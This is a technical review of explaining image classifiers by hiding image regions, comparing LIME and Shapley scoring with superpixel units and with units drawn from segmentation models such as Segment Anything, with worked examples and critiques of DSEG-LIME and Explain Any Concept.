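# Object and Part Segments from Segmentation Models as Units for Explaining Image Classifiers

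## Explaining an image classifier by hiding parts of the image

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as 0.9 for "Labrador", 0.05 for "golden retriever" and almost 0 for "teapot". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from reading the weights why a picture got a particular label. Instead, we can change the picture and see how the probabilities change. For example, we can cover the dog's head and run the classifier again. If the probability of "Labrador" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the head mattered. If it stays the same, either the classifier was relying on something else or the rest of the picture was enough without the head. Such methods need only inputs and outputs, so they apply to any classifier.

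Even a small picture has tens of thousands of pixels, and a list of that many scores would explain nothing. These methods therefore divide the picture into regions called *units*, show or hide each unit as a whole, and give it one score. The algorithm or network that draws the regions is the *segmenter*, and whatever replaces the pixels of a hidden unit (black, grey, an average colour) is the *fill*. For years the usual segmenters grouped neighbouring pixels of similar colour into units known as *superpixels*, without any learned knowledge of objects. Since 2023 several research groups have instead used networks trained to outline objects and their parts. The units these networks produce are called *semantic segments*.

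### LIME, step by step

The best-known method of this family is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for text and images alike. "Local" means that LIME explains one prediction on one picture and makes no claim about the classifier in general. The released code departs from the original paper in some details. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out the mathematics of the image version and set down what the code does by default:

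1. The segmenter divides the image x into d units that form a *partition*, meaning that every pixel belongs to exactly one unit. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments the default segmenter gave about 60 units per image.
2. LIME draws n random binary vectors z in {0,1}^d, with n = 1000. Each entry is a fair coin flip, where 1 means "show this unit" and 0 means "hide it".
3. For each vector LIME builds a perturbed image. Shown units keep their pixels, and hidden units get the fill, by default the unit's own mean colour. (Ribeiro and colleagues greyed them out.)
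4. The classifier runs on all 1000 perturbed images, and LIME records the probability f(xᵢ) of the label in question for each.
5. LIME gives each perturbed image a weight πᵢ that is larger the closer the image is to the original.
6. LIME fits a linear model, the *surrogate*, that predicts the recorded probabilities from the binary vectors.

The last step is an ordinary weighted least-squares problem with a small penalty on large coefficients:

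$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

The default λ is 1, which has little effect with 1000 samples and 60 units. The coefficient βⱼ is the score of unit j. A large positive score means that showing the unit raises the probability of the label, and a negative score means that showing it lowers the probability. LIME usually displays the five units with the largest positive scores and leaves out the rest of the image. The 2016 version differs slightly here too. It first selects a fixed number of units with a sparse regression, then fits weights for only those units.

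The weights in step 5 depend only on the share s of units that are showing:

$$\pi = \exp\left( -\frac{(1-\sqrt{s})^2}{2\nu^2} \right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

LIME gives a weight of 0.98 to an image with nine tenths of its units showing, 0.50 to one with half showing, and 0.02 to one with a tenth showing. These weights strongly favour images near the original, but LIME almost never queries the classifier on such images. With 60 units, each shown or hidden by a fair coin flip, nearly every sample has between 20 and 40 units showing. LIME therefore mostly measures the classifier's behaviour on half-hidden pictures.

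The coefficients have a simple meaning when the weights are all equal, which a very wide kernel (a large ν) approximates. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, with such a kernel and many samples, βⱼ is approximately twice the difference between the average output when unit j is showing and the average output overall. If each unit is shown or hidden with equal probability, this equals the average output with the unit showing minus the average output with it hidden. An important unit can therefore score near zero if its fill resembles it. For example, replacing a patch of even blue with its mean colour changes almost nothing in the image. Some behaviour can't be explained by dividing the image into units at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where the sepia tone doesn't belong to any particular region.

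### The Shapley value

LIME's kernel and penalty are heuristic choices. The main alternative for scoring units comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the units and the payout is the classifier's output. Start from a picture with every unit hidden, reveal the units one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes at the moment unit i appears. The Shapley value of unit i is the average of that change over all possible orders. As a formula, with F the set of all d units and x_S the picture in which only the units in S are showing:

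$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big[ f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S) \Big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the units in S come before i in a random order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among all explanations that give each unit one additive score, only this one has all three of these properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output on the full picture and the output with everything hidden. A unit that is absent from the input gets zero. If the classifier changes so that a unit's contribution grows or stays the same, whichever other units are showing, its score does not fall. LIME's default weights do not recover Shapley values, though a differently weighted regression does.

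Computing a unit's exact Shapley value requires a sum over every subset of the other units. A set of 60 units has about 10¹⁸ subsets, so the Shapley values for an image with that many units have to be estimated from a sample of subsets.

### How superpixel algorithms divide a picture

Four algorithms are common in this literature. SLIC runs k-means clustering on colour and position together, assigning each pixel to the nearest of k moving centres. Quickshift, LIME's default, treats pixels as points in a five-dimensional space of colour and position and moves each one towards the nearest denser spot; pixels that end at the same density peak form a unit. Felzenszwalb's method builds a graph of neighbouring pixels and groups them so that differences within a region stay small and differences between adjacent regions stay large. Watershed treats edge strength as height and floods the resulting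 landscape from chosen markers until the basins meet. Its compact version makes it harder for a marker to flood distant pixels, which gives rounder regions.

These methods can divide the same image into very different numbers of units. In an example from scikit-image, an open-source Python library for image processing, Felzenszwalb's method divides one photo into 194 units, SLIC into 196, Watershed into 256 and Quickshift into 695. The counts depend on settings that the user has to choose. SLIC lets the user request an approximate number of units, while Quickshift and Felzenszwalb's method offer no direct control over the count.

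### What makes an explanation good

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, distinguishes two easily confused qualities of an explanation. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood against snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. An explanation that highlighted the muzzle and ears would seem sensible to most people, since that is how they would recognise a wolf themselves, but it would be wrong about this classifier. LIME's explanation highlighted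 the background instead. Of 27 graduate students with some machine-learning training, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

Nobody knows in advance the correct explanation of a real classifier's decision, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. Each proxy rests on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions can vary across tasks and models as a result. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduce an explanation method and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few pictures that look right.

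The most used proxies for images are the *insertion and deletion scores* from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Both rank the parts of the picture by importance. The deletion test removes parts from the original picture, most important first, and plots the classifier's confidence against the fraction removed. A good explanation makes the curve drop fast, so a small area under it is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the parts in the same order, and a large area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't involve people. Their example is a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. An explanation that highlights the road is correct, but it scores lower if it is judged by its overlap with a box that a person drew around the car.

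These scores also depend on the fill. A classifier may mistake an oval region inserted into a plain canvas for a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues inserted regions into a blurred picture, and used a constant colour for deletion. Others start insertion from black. Scores computed with different fills are not comparable. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps test pictures close to the original, while insertion begins far from it. The paper adds that insertion tends to favour explanations spread widely over the picture.

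Two cruder tests use only the final label. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses a *preservation check*, which counts the images whose predicted label stays the same when only the explanation is visible, and a *deletion check*, which counts those whose label changes when the explanation is hidden. The deletion check, a count of images, can be confused with the deletion score, an area under a curve. Both checks are easier to pass when the explanation covers more of the image, so its size has to be reported too.

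*Local fidelity* is how closely the linear surrogate model reproduces the classifier's outputs on the perturbed images. Researchers often report it as R², the share of the variation in those outputs that the surrogate accounts for. An R² near 1 means that adding up unit scores describes the classifier well on these images, while an R² near 0 means that the scores describe it hardly better than a constant would. A low R² is a reason to distrust the explanation. A high R² shows a good fit only for the units and fill used to produce the perturbed images.

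### What is wrong with superpixels

Colour is a poor guide to object boundaries, so a superpixel algorithm may merge parts of different objects or cut one object into several pieces. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse how such cuts affect LIME's scores for a simple detector that outputs 1 if a certain shape is fully visible and 0 otherwise. A superpixel that contains the whole shape scores 1, but if the shape spans p superpixels, each scores about 1/2^(p−1) under a wide kernel, because random perturbations rarely leave the whole shape visible. With five superpixels, each scores about 0.06, for a total of 0.31, even though the output depends entirely on the shape. Shapley values would give each 0.2. LIME's scores fall just as much if only a sliver of the shape crosses a boundary.

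The opposite error is to merge unrelated things into one unit. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) examined a classifier of scanned documents from a collection with a known shortcut, in which many pages carry a printed identification code that gives away their class. With units drawn around lines of text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC superpixels, which tend to blend a small code into the surrounding paper, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. An analyst using SLIC would mostly have missed the shortcut. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets the user draw the units by hand, because its developers ran into similar trouble with medical images.

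The third complaint is that the explanation changes with the superpixel algorithm. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells and ran LIME on 85 infected cells that it had classified correctly. They varied only the superpixel method and compared the most important superpixel with the area a person had marked as relevant. They measured the match with the Jaccard coefficient, the overlap of two areas divided by their union, where 1 is a perfect match.

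| Superpixel method | Mean Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 |

The ranking deserves little weight. Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except the default Quickshift to maximise this same coefficient, and they say the order would probably change for large, uneven features, which Compact Watershed's small, even units would fit badly. The coefficient also measures plausibility, meaning agreement with a person. The variation between explanations is a more reliable finding. With the same classifier and images, the region that LIME presented as the reason for the diagnosis changed a great deal, even between two settings of one algorithm. At least some of those explanations must have depended more on the segmenter than on the network.

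Knab and colleagues kept LIME's regression but took the units from Segment Anything, a segmentation network published in 2023. If a classifier responds to whole objects and their parts, units that follow objects should suit it better than patches of colour. But the wolf classifier responded to snow, and a classifier may not divide a scene where a segmentation network does. Do semantic segments make explanations more faithful and easier to understand, or do they mainly impose one network's division of the scene into objects on the explanation of another?

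## Turning a segmentation model's masks into units

LIME needs a partition of the image, with every pixel in exactly one unit. Otherwise, its binary vector doesn't determine whether each pixel is kept or replaced by the fill. Segmentation networks return *masks*, or sets of pixels, which don't always form a partition because they can overlap or leave parts of the image uncovered.

Overlaps and gaps between masks both distort the scores. Suppose a network returns one mask for a car and another for its door, and LIME treats both as units. Some of the random vectors will hide the car and show the door. If a pixel appears only when every unit containing it is showing, the door's entry makes no difference in the half of the samples that hide the car. Under a wide kernel, the door's score is then about half the effect it has when the car is showing. With gaps, LIME never hides the pixels that belong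 to no unit, so if the classifier relies on those pixels, no unit's score reflects it.

### Meaningful regions before Segment Anything

Several years before general segmentation networks existed, researchers tried to build meaningful units from superpixels. ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues published in 2019, cuts many pictures of one class into superpixels and groups those that produce similar activations inside the classifier. Each group is treated as a "concept". For jeeps, one group might contain wheels and another number plates. ACE scores each concept with the earlier technique TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how often a small shift of the classifier's activations towards the concept raises the output for the class.

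In *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) built on this recipe with a method called CONE-SHAP. They ran SLIC on every picture three times, asking for 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, because a single setting can miss things. In one of their examples, a single setting split a basketball player's jersey in two. They enlarged each superpixel to full picture size, ran it through the classifier and recorded the activations of a late layer. They then used k-means to group the superpixels into 20 concepts per class, assuming that an object seldom has more than 20 meaningful concepts.

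The classifier therefore helps determine which regions are grouped together, although SLIC still draws the outlines by colour. SAM's outlines follow objects much better, but they do not depend on the classifier.

Li and colleagues criticised ACE for giving each concept a single score for the whole class, so that a steering wheel gets the same importance in every photo of a car, including photos that show no steering wheel. Their method, CONE-SHAP, scores each superpixel in each image with an approximate Shapley value, computed using only that superpixel and a few of its neighbours, meaning superpixels that touch it or belong to the same concept. Averaging these scores over a concept gives its importance for the class. On 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, removing the five concepts that CONE-SHAP ranked highest cut a standard classifier's accuracy to 4.7%, compared with 17.9% for ACE's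 top five.

Most of that gap comes from hiding regions in the actual picture, and little of it from using Shapley values. A simpler baseline that Li and colleagues call occlusion, which scores a superpixel by how much the output changes when it is removed, reached 8.4%. With only the top concept removed, occlusion and CONE-SHAP were nearly equal at 34.6% and 34.2%, while ACE was at 61.0%.

In *LIMEcraft*, a person picks out the meaningful regions by outlining an object by hand or uploading a finished mask. K-means then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no superpixel crosses the outline. The tool suggests how many superpixels to use in each area to keep them equal in size. For example, if the outline encloses a tenth of the picture and the user wants 50 units, it suggests 5 inside and 45 outside. The user can ask for more inside where the object has fine detail. Quickshift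 has particular trouble with noisy pictures, half-covered objects and patterns such as zebra stripes, and a hand-drawn outline avoids most of these problems.

An outlined region can also be edited instead of hidden. When the developers recoloured an outlined mole, a skin-lesion classifier's prediction changed from "melanocytic nevus" at 55% to "benign keratosis-like" at 99.8%. Hiding the mole could have shown that it mattered, but not that its colour did. But people have to draw the outlines, and they will mostly outline things they already suspect matter.

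*Characterizing a scene recognition model* (Escudero-Viñolo, Bescós and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that label a whole scene, such as "bedroom" or "kitchen". It gets its units from semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel one label from a fixed list (bed, wall, floor), and perturbs the pixels of one label at a time. These units already partition the image, and they have names. But semantic segmentation doesn't separate objects of the same kind, so six chairs around a table make one unit. An object that isn't on the list has to go under some other label.

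### What Segment Anything returns

Meta released Segment Anything (SAM) in April 2023, after training it on about 1.1 billion masks in 11 million pictures. SAM takes a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns an unlabeled mask of whatever is there. One point is often ambiguous, since a click on a door handle could refer to the handle, the door or the car. SAM can therefore return three masks for a point, typically a whole, a part and a smaller part, each with an estimate of its quality.

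To segment a whole picture without a user, the released code generates the prompts automatically. With the default settings it works like this:

1. It lays a grid of 32 by 32 points over the picture, which makes 1,024 prompts and up to 3,072 masks.
2. It discards masks with a predicted quality below 0.88. The predicted quality is SAM's estimate of the Jaccard coefficient between its mask and the true outline.
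3. It discards unstable masks. SAM computes a number for every pixel, and the mask consists of the pixels above a cutoff. The code draws each mask with a slightly stricter cutoff and a slightly looser one, and divides the smaller area by the larger. The result has to reach 0.95.
4. It removes duplicates. When the bounding boxes of two masks have a Jaccard coefficient above 0.7, it keeps only the mask with the higher predicted quality.

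A road sign with crisp edges might cover 9,800 pixels under the strict cutoff and 10,000 under the loose one, so it passes the stability test with a score of 0.98. A soft shadow that covers 7,000 pixels under the strict cutoff and 10,000 under the loose one fails. Shadows, haze and blurred backgrounds are therefore likely to end up as gaps. Small objects can also be missed, because the points are 32 pixels apart in an image 1,024 pixels wide, and an object that sits between them gets no prompt of its own.

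The duplicate filter doesn't remove all overlapping masks. A door's bounding box is much smaller than the car's, so their IoU is far below 0.7 and both masks survive. This is useful for looking at parts, but the output doesn't record which masks lie inside which. The masks also have no names, but LIME doesn't need them, and a person looking at a highlighted region can usually name it.

### SAM 2, SAM 3 and DETR

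SAM 2, which Meta released in 2024, extends SAM's prompting to video. The user marks an object in one frame and the network tracks it through the others. For a still image, it produces overlapping, unlabeled masks, as SAM does. Tracking matters more for explaining video classifiers, where a unit can be the same dog in every frame of a clip instead of a patch of one frame. *Here comes the SAM*, by Paiva, Teixeira and Teichrieb, uses SAM 2 in this way to build units for a LIME-like method.

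SAM 3 followed in November 2025. It still accepts points, but its main prompt is a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", and it returns a separate mask for every object that fits, or none if nothing does. Units would then have names, but somebody has to choose the phrases, and any part of the image that no phrase covers is left without a unit. A user explaining the wolf classifier from the husky experiment would have to think of typing "snow", when the explanation was supposed to reveal that snow mattered.

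DETR (Detection Transformer, 2020) is older than all of these. Its *panoptic* version gives every pixel a category and separates individual countable objects, so two neighbouring dogs are two regions and the grass behind them is a third. It drops detections with low confidence and then assigns each pixel to the remaining mask that scores highest there, so the regions don't overlap. The categories come from a fixed list, with 133 in the benchmark used to test DETR.

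| Network | Usual prompt | Do masks overlap? | Names | Whole picture covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Grid of points | Yes | No | No |
| SAM 2, on a still picture | Grid of points | Yes | No | No |
| SAM 3 | Noun phrases | They can, between phrases | Yes | Only if the phrases cover it |
| DETR, panoptic | None | No | Yes, from a fixed list | Yes |

DETR's output needs no conversion for use in LIME, which makes it look like the best match on paper. Knab and colleagues tried it and found that it often divided pictures in ways that don't correspond to things people would recognise. On their measure of explanation size, its explanations scored 0.34, against 0.15 for SLIC on the same 50 pictures, so DETR's units tended to be large. It also gave them no way to go from an object to its parts.

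Knab and colleagues also tried SAM 2 and reported better results than with SAM on most of their measures. However, they ran SAM 2 with a stability threshold of 0.8. If they kept SAM's default of 0.95 in the earlier runs, as their description of the set-up suggests, the different threshold may explain some or all of the improvement. They say that SAM can give similar explanations when its mask-generation settings are adjusted. So a segmenter's settings can matter about as much as the choice of segmenter, as was also true of Quickshift.

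### From masks to a partition in DSEG-LIME

The method that Knab and colleagues built around SAM is called DSEG-LIME (Data-Driven Segmentation LIME). It converts the masks into units as follows:

1. Run SAM's automatic generator with 32 points per side.
2. Discard every mask smaller than θ = 500 pixels.
3. For pairs of masks, compute how much of one lies inside the other. If the ratio reaches a threshold t, make the inner mask a child of the outer one. The result is a tree, with whole objects at the top and their parts below.
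4. Take the masks at the top level, meaning those that lie inside no other mask, as the units.
5. Give each uncovered area to the nearest unit.

This produced an average of 21 units per picture on their 100 test pictures, roughly a third of the 60 or so that Garreau and Mardaoui got from LIME's default segmenter. DSEG-LIME can use the lower levels of the tree in a second round, where it splits the most important units into their parts and scores those.

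Step 3 initially gives a hubcap two parents, because it lies inside both a wheel and the car. The pseudocode removes the extra connections by keeping "the shortest path with the highest total weight", but for the hubcap these are different paths. The direct link from the car is the shortest, while the path through the wheel has two links and so a higher total weight. The choice between them affects only the lower levels.

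An example photograph of 500 by 375 pixels shows a parked car, with a small free-standing sign in front of a wall. SAM returns a mask of 40,000 pixels for the car and one of 6,000 for its door. Of the door mask's pixels, 5,700 lie inside the car mask, and the other 300 fall outside it because the two outlines don't quite agree. SAM also returns a mask of 300 pixels for the sign and one of 60,000 for the wall, with a hole where the sign stands.

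The size filter removes only the sign, since 300 is less than 500. The car and door share 5,700 pixels, which is 95% of the door's area, so the overlap ratio is 0.95 and the door becomes a child of the car for any t up to 0.95. The top level now contains the car, the wall and any other remaining SAM masks, such as the road, but the door is no longer a separate unit.

That leaves two gaps of 300 pixels each. One is the part of the door that stuck out of the car mask, which now belongs to no top-level mask. Its nearest unit is almost certainly the car, which grows to 40,300 pixels. The other is the hole in the wall, which joins the wall and brings it to 60,300 pixels.

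The first repair is harmless, since those pixels were part of the car anyway. The second can mislead, because LIME now hides the sign whenever it hides the wall. If the classifier's output depends on the sign, the explanation will highlight the wall, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the sign, which makes up half a percent of the unit. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that filling gaps makes the concepts less distinct, but say it improves the explanations.

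### Which area goes in the denominator

The paper defines the overlap ratio in two ways that don't agree. The main text has the first formula and the pseudocode has the second:

$$\frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|} \qquad\qquad M[i,j] = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i|}$$

The formula in the text divides by the area of the second mask, but the one in the pseudocode divides by the area of the first. With the car first and the door second, the text's formula gives 5,700 / 6,000 = 0.95, and the pseudocode's gives 5,700 / 40,000 = 0.14. At a threshold of, say, 0.5, the door is part of the car under the text's formula but unconnected to it under the pseudocode's. In the second case, both masks would stay at the top level and overlap, which the tree is meant to prevent.

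The pseudocode is still wrong if the order is swapped. With the door first and the car second, it computes 0.95 but draws the connection from the door to the car. If connections run from parent to child, as they do in the paper's description of the tree, this makes the car a part of the door. The loop also visits each pair only once, in the order the masks are listed, and the pseudocode doesn't sort them by size. Even the formula in the text would fail to identify the door as part of the car if the door came first in the list.

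This is probably a mistake in the write-up and not in the experiments, because the hierarchy is correct in the paper's examples, where an airliner is one unit at the top level and its components appear below it. Anyone who reimplements the method should divide by the area of the smaller mask, regardless of the order of the two masks, and make the smaller mask the child. SAM's duplicate filter has already removed most pairs of nearly equal size, where it would be unclear which mask is the child.

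The threshold t is harder to reconstruct, because Knab and colleagues don't give its value. It matters in cases less clear-cut than the door. Suppose a cyclist's mask covers 10,000 pixels and 3,000 of them also fall in the car mask, because SAM included a leg in both. At t = 0.3 the cyclist becomes a part of the car and loses its own score. At t = 0.9 the cyclist and the car are separate units, as most people would want, but both contain those 3,000 pixels. Knab and colleagues say that the final units don't overlap, but they don't explain how to divide pixels that two top-level masks share. A simple rule could be to give them to the smaller mask, because the smaller object is more often in front. If t is very close to 1, a door at 0.95 would count as a separate object, since SAM's outlines are never perfectly nested.

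### How much the 500-pixel threshold decides

Knab and colleagues tested the size threshold θ at 100, 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pixels. For each value, they counted the segments at successive stages of the conversion and measured how much of the image was uncovered before the gaps were filled. Raising θ left fewer segments at every stage and more empty space, which grew most sharply at 1,000 and 2,000. This growth is expected, because each discarded mask that wasn't inside a larger one leaves a hole. They chose 500 to balance keeping detail with limiting the gaps.

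The ablation measures the segmentation, not the explanations. It doesn't compare LIME's output at different thresholds, so it doesn't show whether explanations at 500 are more faithful than at 100. It also doesn't test the claim that filling the gaps helps, which would require a comparison with another treatment, such as putting all the uncovered pixels into one background unit. In the example, a background unit would have kept the sign out of the wall's unit but grouped it with all the other uncovered pixels, so it isn't obviously better.

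Another problem is that θ is an absolute number of pixels. In the 500 by 375 photograph, 500 pixels are 0.27% of the picture. In a 12-megapixel phone photo they are 0.004%, so the filter removes almost nothing. SAM's grid, by contrast, has 32 points per side whatever the size of the picture. If we double the width and height of the car photograph, the sign covers 1,200 pixels instead of 300, so it passes the filter and becomes a unit with its own score, provided SAM finds it again. Most classifiers first shrink their input to a fixed size, so the classifier would receive almost the same picture in both cases, and only the explanation would change. Setting the threshold as a share of the picture would avoid this.

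## Scoring the segments with linear surrogates and Shapley values

DSEG-LIME uses the same arithmetic as LIME but fits one coefficient per segment instead of one per superpixel. Knab and colleagues ran the classifier on 256 perturbed images per picture, instead of LIME's default 1,000, and filled each hidden segment with its mean colour. Pictures had 21 segments on average, which leaves far fewer coefficients to estimate than 60 superpixels would. Each segment is visible in about half of the 256 images.

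To measure the remaining noise, Knab and colleagues explained every picture 16 times and took the standard deviation of each coefficient over the runs. It averaged 0.010 for EfficientNetB4, the main classifier in their tests, and 0.021 for ResNet-101, an older one. On ResNet-101, a segment with a true score of 0.10 would therefore usually come out between 0.08 and 0.12, which is precise enough to pick out a dominant object but not to rank two minor ones. SLIC gave almost the same figures, 0.011 and 0.019, when tuned to produce a similar number of units. So the number of units seems to matter more for this kind of stability than whether the units are objects.

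Standard LIME displays five units, while DSEG-LIME displays at most three, and only those scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A photo of an airliner can therefore have a one-segment explanation, but the rule fails for images with very few segments. With three segments, for example, the highest score can be at most 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, so no segment can qualify.

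Knab and colleagues also tested three modified versions of LIME. SLIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs, GLIME draws its samples differently, and BayLIME can use prior knowledge about the scores. With SAM segments, hiding the explanation changed the label on 72 of 100 pictures under plain LIME and on 74 under each variant. With SLIC segments, the count was 39 or 40 for all four methods. The variants did better than plain LIME on one measure, the area under the confidence curve when segments were removed in order of score until the label changed. Lower is better, and the area was 1.12 for plain LIME and between 0.44 and 0.50 for the variants. The segments were the same each time, so the difference comes from the scores.

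The optional second round can narrow an explanation. In one example, EfficientNetB4 labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra as "zebra". The first round highlighted the whole animal, and the second picked out the striped areas. Running the regression twice took 47.6 seconds per picture, compared with 22.9 for a single round with SLIC. According to the main text, the second round keeps the other top-level segments alongside the new parts, but in the pseudocode it keeps only the parts. In the pseudocode version, filling the gaps would assign the sky around an airliner to its nearest wing, so the wing's score would include the effect of the sky.

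### A Shapley value worked out by hand

A photo shows a dog, a guitar and a background, and these are the only three units. Suppose the classifier gives the label "golden retriever" the following probabilities when only some of them are showing:

| Units showing | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.70 |
| Guitar | 0.10 |
| Background | 0.05 |
| Dog and guitar | 0.85 |
| Dog and background | 0.75 |
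| Guitar and background | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.90 |

Three units can appear in six orders. For each order, the table below lists how much the probability rises when each unit appears.

| Order of appearance | Dog | Guitar | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, guitar, background | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Dog, background, guitar | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Guitar, dog, background | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
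| Guitar, background, dog | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Background, dog, guitar | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Background, guitar, dog | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.708** | **0.108** | **0.033** |

The three values add up to 0.85, the difference between the scores for the full picture (0.90) and the empty one (0.05). The guitar adds only 0.05 by itself but 0.15 next to the dog. Its value of 0.108 doesn't show this interaction, and neither would any other single score for the guitar.

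LIME gives nearly the same answer here. If it weighted all eight pictures equally, its coefficients would be 0.7125 for the dog, 0.1125 for the guitar and 0.0375 for the background, which add up to 0.8625, slightly too much. The linear fit has an R² of 0.996. LIME and Shapley values differ more when many units have to be visible together, as with the shape detector whose shape spans five superpixels. If one segment covers the whole shape, both methods give it 1. The choice between them therefore matters less for segments that match what the classifier responds to than it does for superpixels.

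Each extra unit doubles the number of queries needed for exact Shapley values. Three units take 8 queries and ten take 2¹⁰ = 1,024, about the same as LIME's default. DSEG-LIME's average of 21 segments would take 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. A machine that classifies 1,000 pictures a second would need about one second for ten segments and 35 minutes for 21. Exact values are therefore practical for a picture with ten or so segments, but for 21 most people would want an estimate. The simplest estimate averages over a random selection of orders. All orders share the empty picture and the full one, so with 21 units each order takes 20 new queries, and 50 orders take about as many queries as default LIME.

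### Explain Any Concept

The best-known method for scoring SAM segments with Shapley values is Explain Any Concept (EAC; Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which appeared the same year as SAM and has three phases.

In the first phase, SAM segments the picture, and its masks become the players, which Sun and colleagues call concepts. They describe nothing like DSEG-LIME's tree for handling overlapping masks. Suppose the car and its door are both players, and hiding either one hides the door's pixels. The door's effect then appears only when both are showing, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between the car and the door.

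The second phase builds a cheap stand-in for the classifier. ResNet-50, the classifier in their main tests, is typical of many image networks in having two parts. A long stack of layers turns the picture into a list of features, 2,048 numbers in this case, and one last layer turns the features into a score for each label. Nearly all the computing time goes into the first part. EAC replaces that part with a small function h and keeps the last layer:

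$$f'(b) = f_{fc}(h(b)), \qquad b \in \{0,1\}^n, \quad h: \{0,1\}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$$

Here b records which of the n concepts are visible, m is the number of features, and f_fc is the classifier's own last, fully connected layer. To train h, EAC hides random sets of concepts, runs the real classifier on the resulting pictures and records the probabilities of all the labels. It then adjusts h until f′ reproduces those probabilities, keeping f_fc frozen. Each picture needs its own h, so Sun and colleagues call the scheme *per-input equivalence*.

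The third phase estimates the Shapley values from f′. For each concept, EAC samples K sets of the other concepts and averages the change in output when the concept joins them:

$$\hat\phi_{c_i} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\hat u(S_k \cup \{c_i\}) - \hat u(S_k)\big]$$

û(S) is the surrogate's probability for the original label when only the concepts in S are showing. For a plain average to give the Shapley values, the sampler must first pick a set size, with all sizes equally likely, and then pick a random set of that size. If it instead included each concept with probability 1/2, as LIME does, the average would converge to the coefficients of the equally weighted LIME (0.7125 for the dog instead of 0.708).

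EAC then displays the set of concepts with the largest total value. Taken literally, this rule selects every concept with a positive value. In the dog and guitar example, all three values are positive, so the explanation would be the whole picture. A usable explanation also needs a limit on the number of concepts.

### What the EAC surrogate saves

Sun and colleagues used 50,000 samples, and explaining each ImageNet image took about 245 seconds. The same sampling on the original classifier took more than 24 hours for a single image, and they left that option out of their results. They add that using slightly fewer samples didn't help enough.

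The 24 hours are due more to very dense sampling than to Shapley values themselves. If K is 50,000 for each concept, as the formula suggests, a picture with 21 concepts needs 50,000 × 21 × 2 = 2.1 million queries, as many as the exact calculation. With ten concepts, sampling would take a million queries and the exact calculation 1,024. The sampling is also more precise than necessary. If a concept's contribution varies between sets with a standard deviation of 0.1, 50,000 samples reduce the error to about 0.0004, and the error from replacing ResNet-50 with a small function is probably much larger. With 100 samples per concept, the error would be 0.01, similar to DSEG-LIME's. At the speed Sun and colleagues report, the original classifier would then need about three minutes, roughly EAC's running time with its surrogate.

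Reusing the last layer seems to make the surrogate better. Sun and colleagues compared EAC with a version that has the same structure but learns its own last layer, and with a plain linear surrogate. On ImageNet, the insertion scores were 81.8 for EAC, 50.4 for the version with its own last layer and 78.1 for the linear surrogate, which took only 36 seconds. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, EAC's lead over the linear surrogate was wider, at 87.1 to 74.9.

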